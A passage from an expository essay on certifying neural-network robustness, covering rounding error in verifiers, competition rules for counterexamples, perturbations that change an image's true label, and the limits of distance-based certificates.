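Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but wrote the certifier in ordinary Python. The results cover fully connected networks and assume standard rounding. TensorFlow, a widely used library, deviates from the standard by replacing extremely small numbers with zero, and Murray's proof for that case has not been checked in Rocq. A user therefore has to check that the deployed program meets the assumptions.

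Another option is to eliminate rounding error. Jia and Rinard point out that if weights and internal values are all multiples of fixed steps that are large compared with any possible error, the program can round each result to the exact answer. Binarised networks are the extreme case of this approach, and verifiers for them can be both sound and complete.

### What counts as a counterexample

Rounding can make two verifiers disagree, so the organisers of the annual verification competition needed a rule for such cases. In earlier years, they accepted a counterexample even if it broke the input limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the problem, because one verifier could prove that no adversarial example exists within the limits while another found one just outside them, and both answers would count as correct.

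Since 2026, the altered input has had to satisfy the limits exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of one software library on a processor, and a counterexample can overturn another verifier's proof only if it passes this test with no tolerance. If the output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but a verifier that returned a proof is not penalised. Two verifiers can therefore still earn points for opposite answers to the same case.

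The organisers acknowledge that their reference program also rounds, so it may disagree with the exact network that most verifiers reason about. Specifying which software to use makes the verdicts reproducible, but it cannot provide "an implementation-independent notion of validity" for borderline cases. The rules also test proofs only indirectly, since a verifier loses points for a false proof only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample.

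### When the change alters what the image shows

Even a proof about the exact program and device in use can certify the wrong behaviour, because the worst-case loss compares the network's output on the altered image with the original image's label. If an allowed change turns a 3 into an 8, a network that still outputs "3" has a low loss and counts as robust, while one that correctly outputs "8" counts as fooled.

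This can happen at limits researchers have used on MNIST. With ε = 0.4, an attacker can draw new strokes with a brightness of 0.4 on the black background and fade the old strokes from 1 to 0.6. The new strokes are two thirds as bright as the old ones, and a person may well read them as part of the digit. A network can be robust to such changes by ignoring faint strokes, roughly as the threshold filters in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network do. Tjeng and colleagues proved that no change within ε = 0.4 could alter one network's answer on 51% of test images.

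Let $c$ be a network's certified accuracy, and let $s$ be the share of images whose correct label some allowed change alters. On any image in both groups, the network's answer provably stays the same while the correct answer does not. The two groups must overlap on at least

$$c+s-1$$

of all images. If $c$ is 90% and $s$ is 30%, at least 20% of images have both a certificate and an allowed change that makes the network wrong. A perfect classifier could reach a certified accuracy of only 70%, so beyond that point a higher score means more errors of this kind. No verifier can compute $s$, because it depends on what people see in the altered images.

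Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, prove that accuracy under any allowed attack is at least as high as certified accuracy. The theorem assumes that images from different classes are at least 2ε apart and that the correct label stays the same throughout each image's allowed set. They treat the second assumption as achievable once the first holds. But distance between classes shows only that some rule could give every image in an allowed set the same label, and people may not follow that rule. Two MNIST digits from different classes usually differ by nearly the full brightness range at some pixel, so they are more than 0.8 apart, as the first assumption requires when ε is 0.4. A person might still see a different digit after pixel changes of 0.4.

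A smaller ε makes label changes less likely. An attacker limited to 8 brightness levels can hardly change what a photograph shows, so label changes matter more for the MNIST results than for the CIFAR-10 results.

### Attacks outside the allowed set

A smaller allowed set also leaves out more attacks. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel at a sharp edge white, which changes it by 255 brightness levels, but the certificate covers changes of only up to 8. Mangal and colleagues list physical attacks that are very different from a small change to every pixel, including patterned glasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition and patches that make a vehicle mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

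Researchers can certify some of these changes by describing them differently. A rotation changes many pixels by large amounts, but the angle alone determines all of those changes, so a verifier can bound the network's scores over a range of angles instead of a range of pixel values. The certificate then covers those rotations, but combining them with other changes requires a separate proof. A patch is harder to describe because its position, shape and pattern can all vary.

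Text has no obvious equivalent of a small shift. One option is to let an attacker replace words with listed synonyms, which gives a finite set of versions. A sentence of 20 words with five synonyms for each has about 3.7 quadrillion versions, though a verifier may be able to bound the loss on all of them at once. Synonyms also don't always preserve meaning, which is a bigger problem. "Inexpensive" and "shoddy" can both replace "cheap", but a hotel review means something different with each. The set also leaves out rephrased sentences and the strings of gibberish that attackers append to requests to get around a language model's safety training.

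One could instead use a second network to test whether two inputs mean the same thing. Mangal and colleagues object that an attacker may be able to fool both networks at once, so a certificate that relies on the second network would be unsound. They conclude that similarity of meaning cannot be specified formally enough for certification, and that simple distances are the practical place to start.

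### Whether distance-based certificates are worth having

Mangal and colleagues defend these certificates while acknowledging that few people use them and that companies deploy vulnerable networks anyway. They discuss the objection that a distance limit is too weak, because real attackers can make larger or different changes, and also too strong, because it assumes that the attacker controls every pixel, when someone wearing patterned glasses controls only some of them.

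They answer that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement. A change that people cannot see should not affect the label, so a network that fails this test is relying on something irrelevant to the task. They also cite evidence that training for this kind of robustness can help against other changes, and they expect the methods to extend to sets such as rotations. A proof also remains valid against new attacks that use only the changes it covers.

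This is a good argument for certifying networks, but it doesn't show that a certified network is secure. An attacker who uploads a photograph has no reason to stay within 8 brightness levels if a small rotation works as well. *Position* adds that practitioners have no clear criteria for choosing between certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" can lead them to expect more protection than they get. This can happen even if every theorem is correct.

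Mangal and colleagues consider certification most useful when it is part of training, because a network trained together with a certifier that needs little compute can be checked quickly. This makes it practical to check each input as it arrives, as Kolter and Wong suggested, and to refuse an answer or ask a person if the check fails. But an attacker can also try to cause refusals. Suppose the network's answer is constant within ε of the original image but not much further out. An attacker who moves the image by ε towards the border between classes leaves the label correct but makes the check fail. To prevent this, the answer must be constant within 2ε of the original, because that region contains everything within ε of the altered image. An operator who needs an answer every time, such as the maker of a self-driving car, therefore has to certify against changes twice as large as the attacker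 can make.
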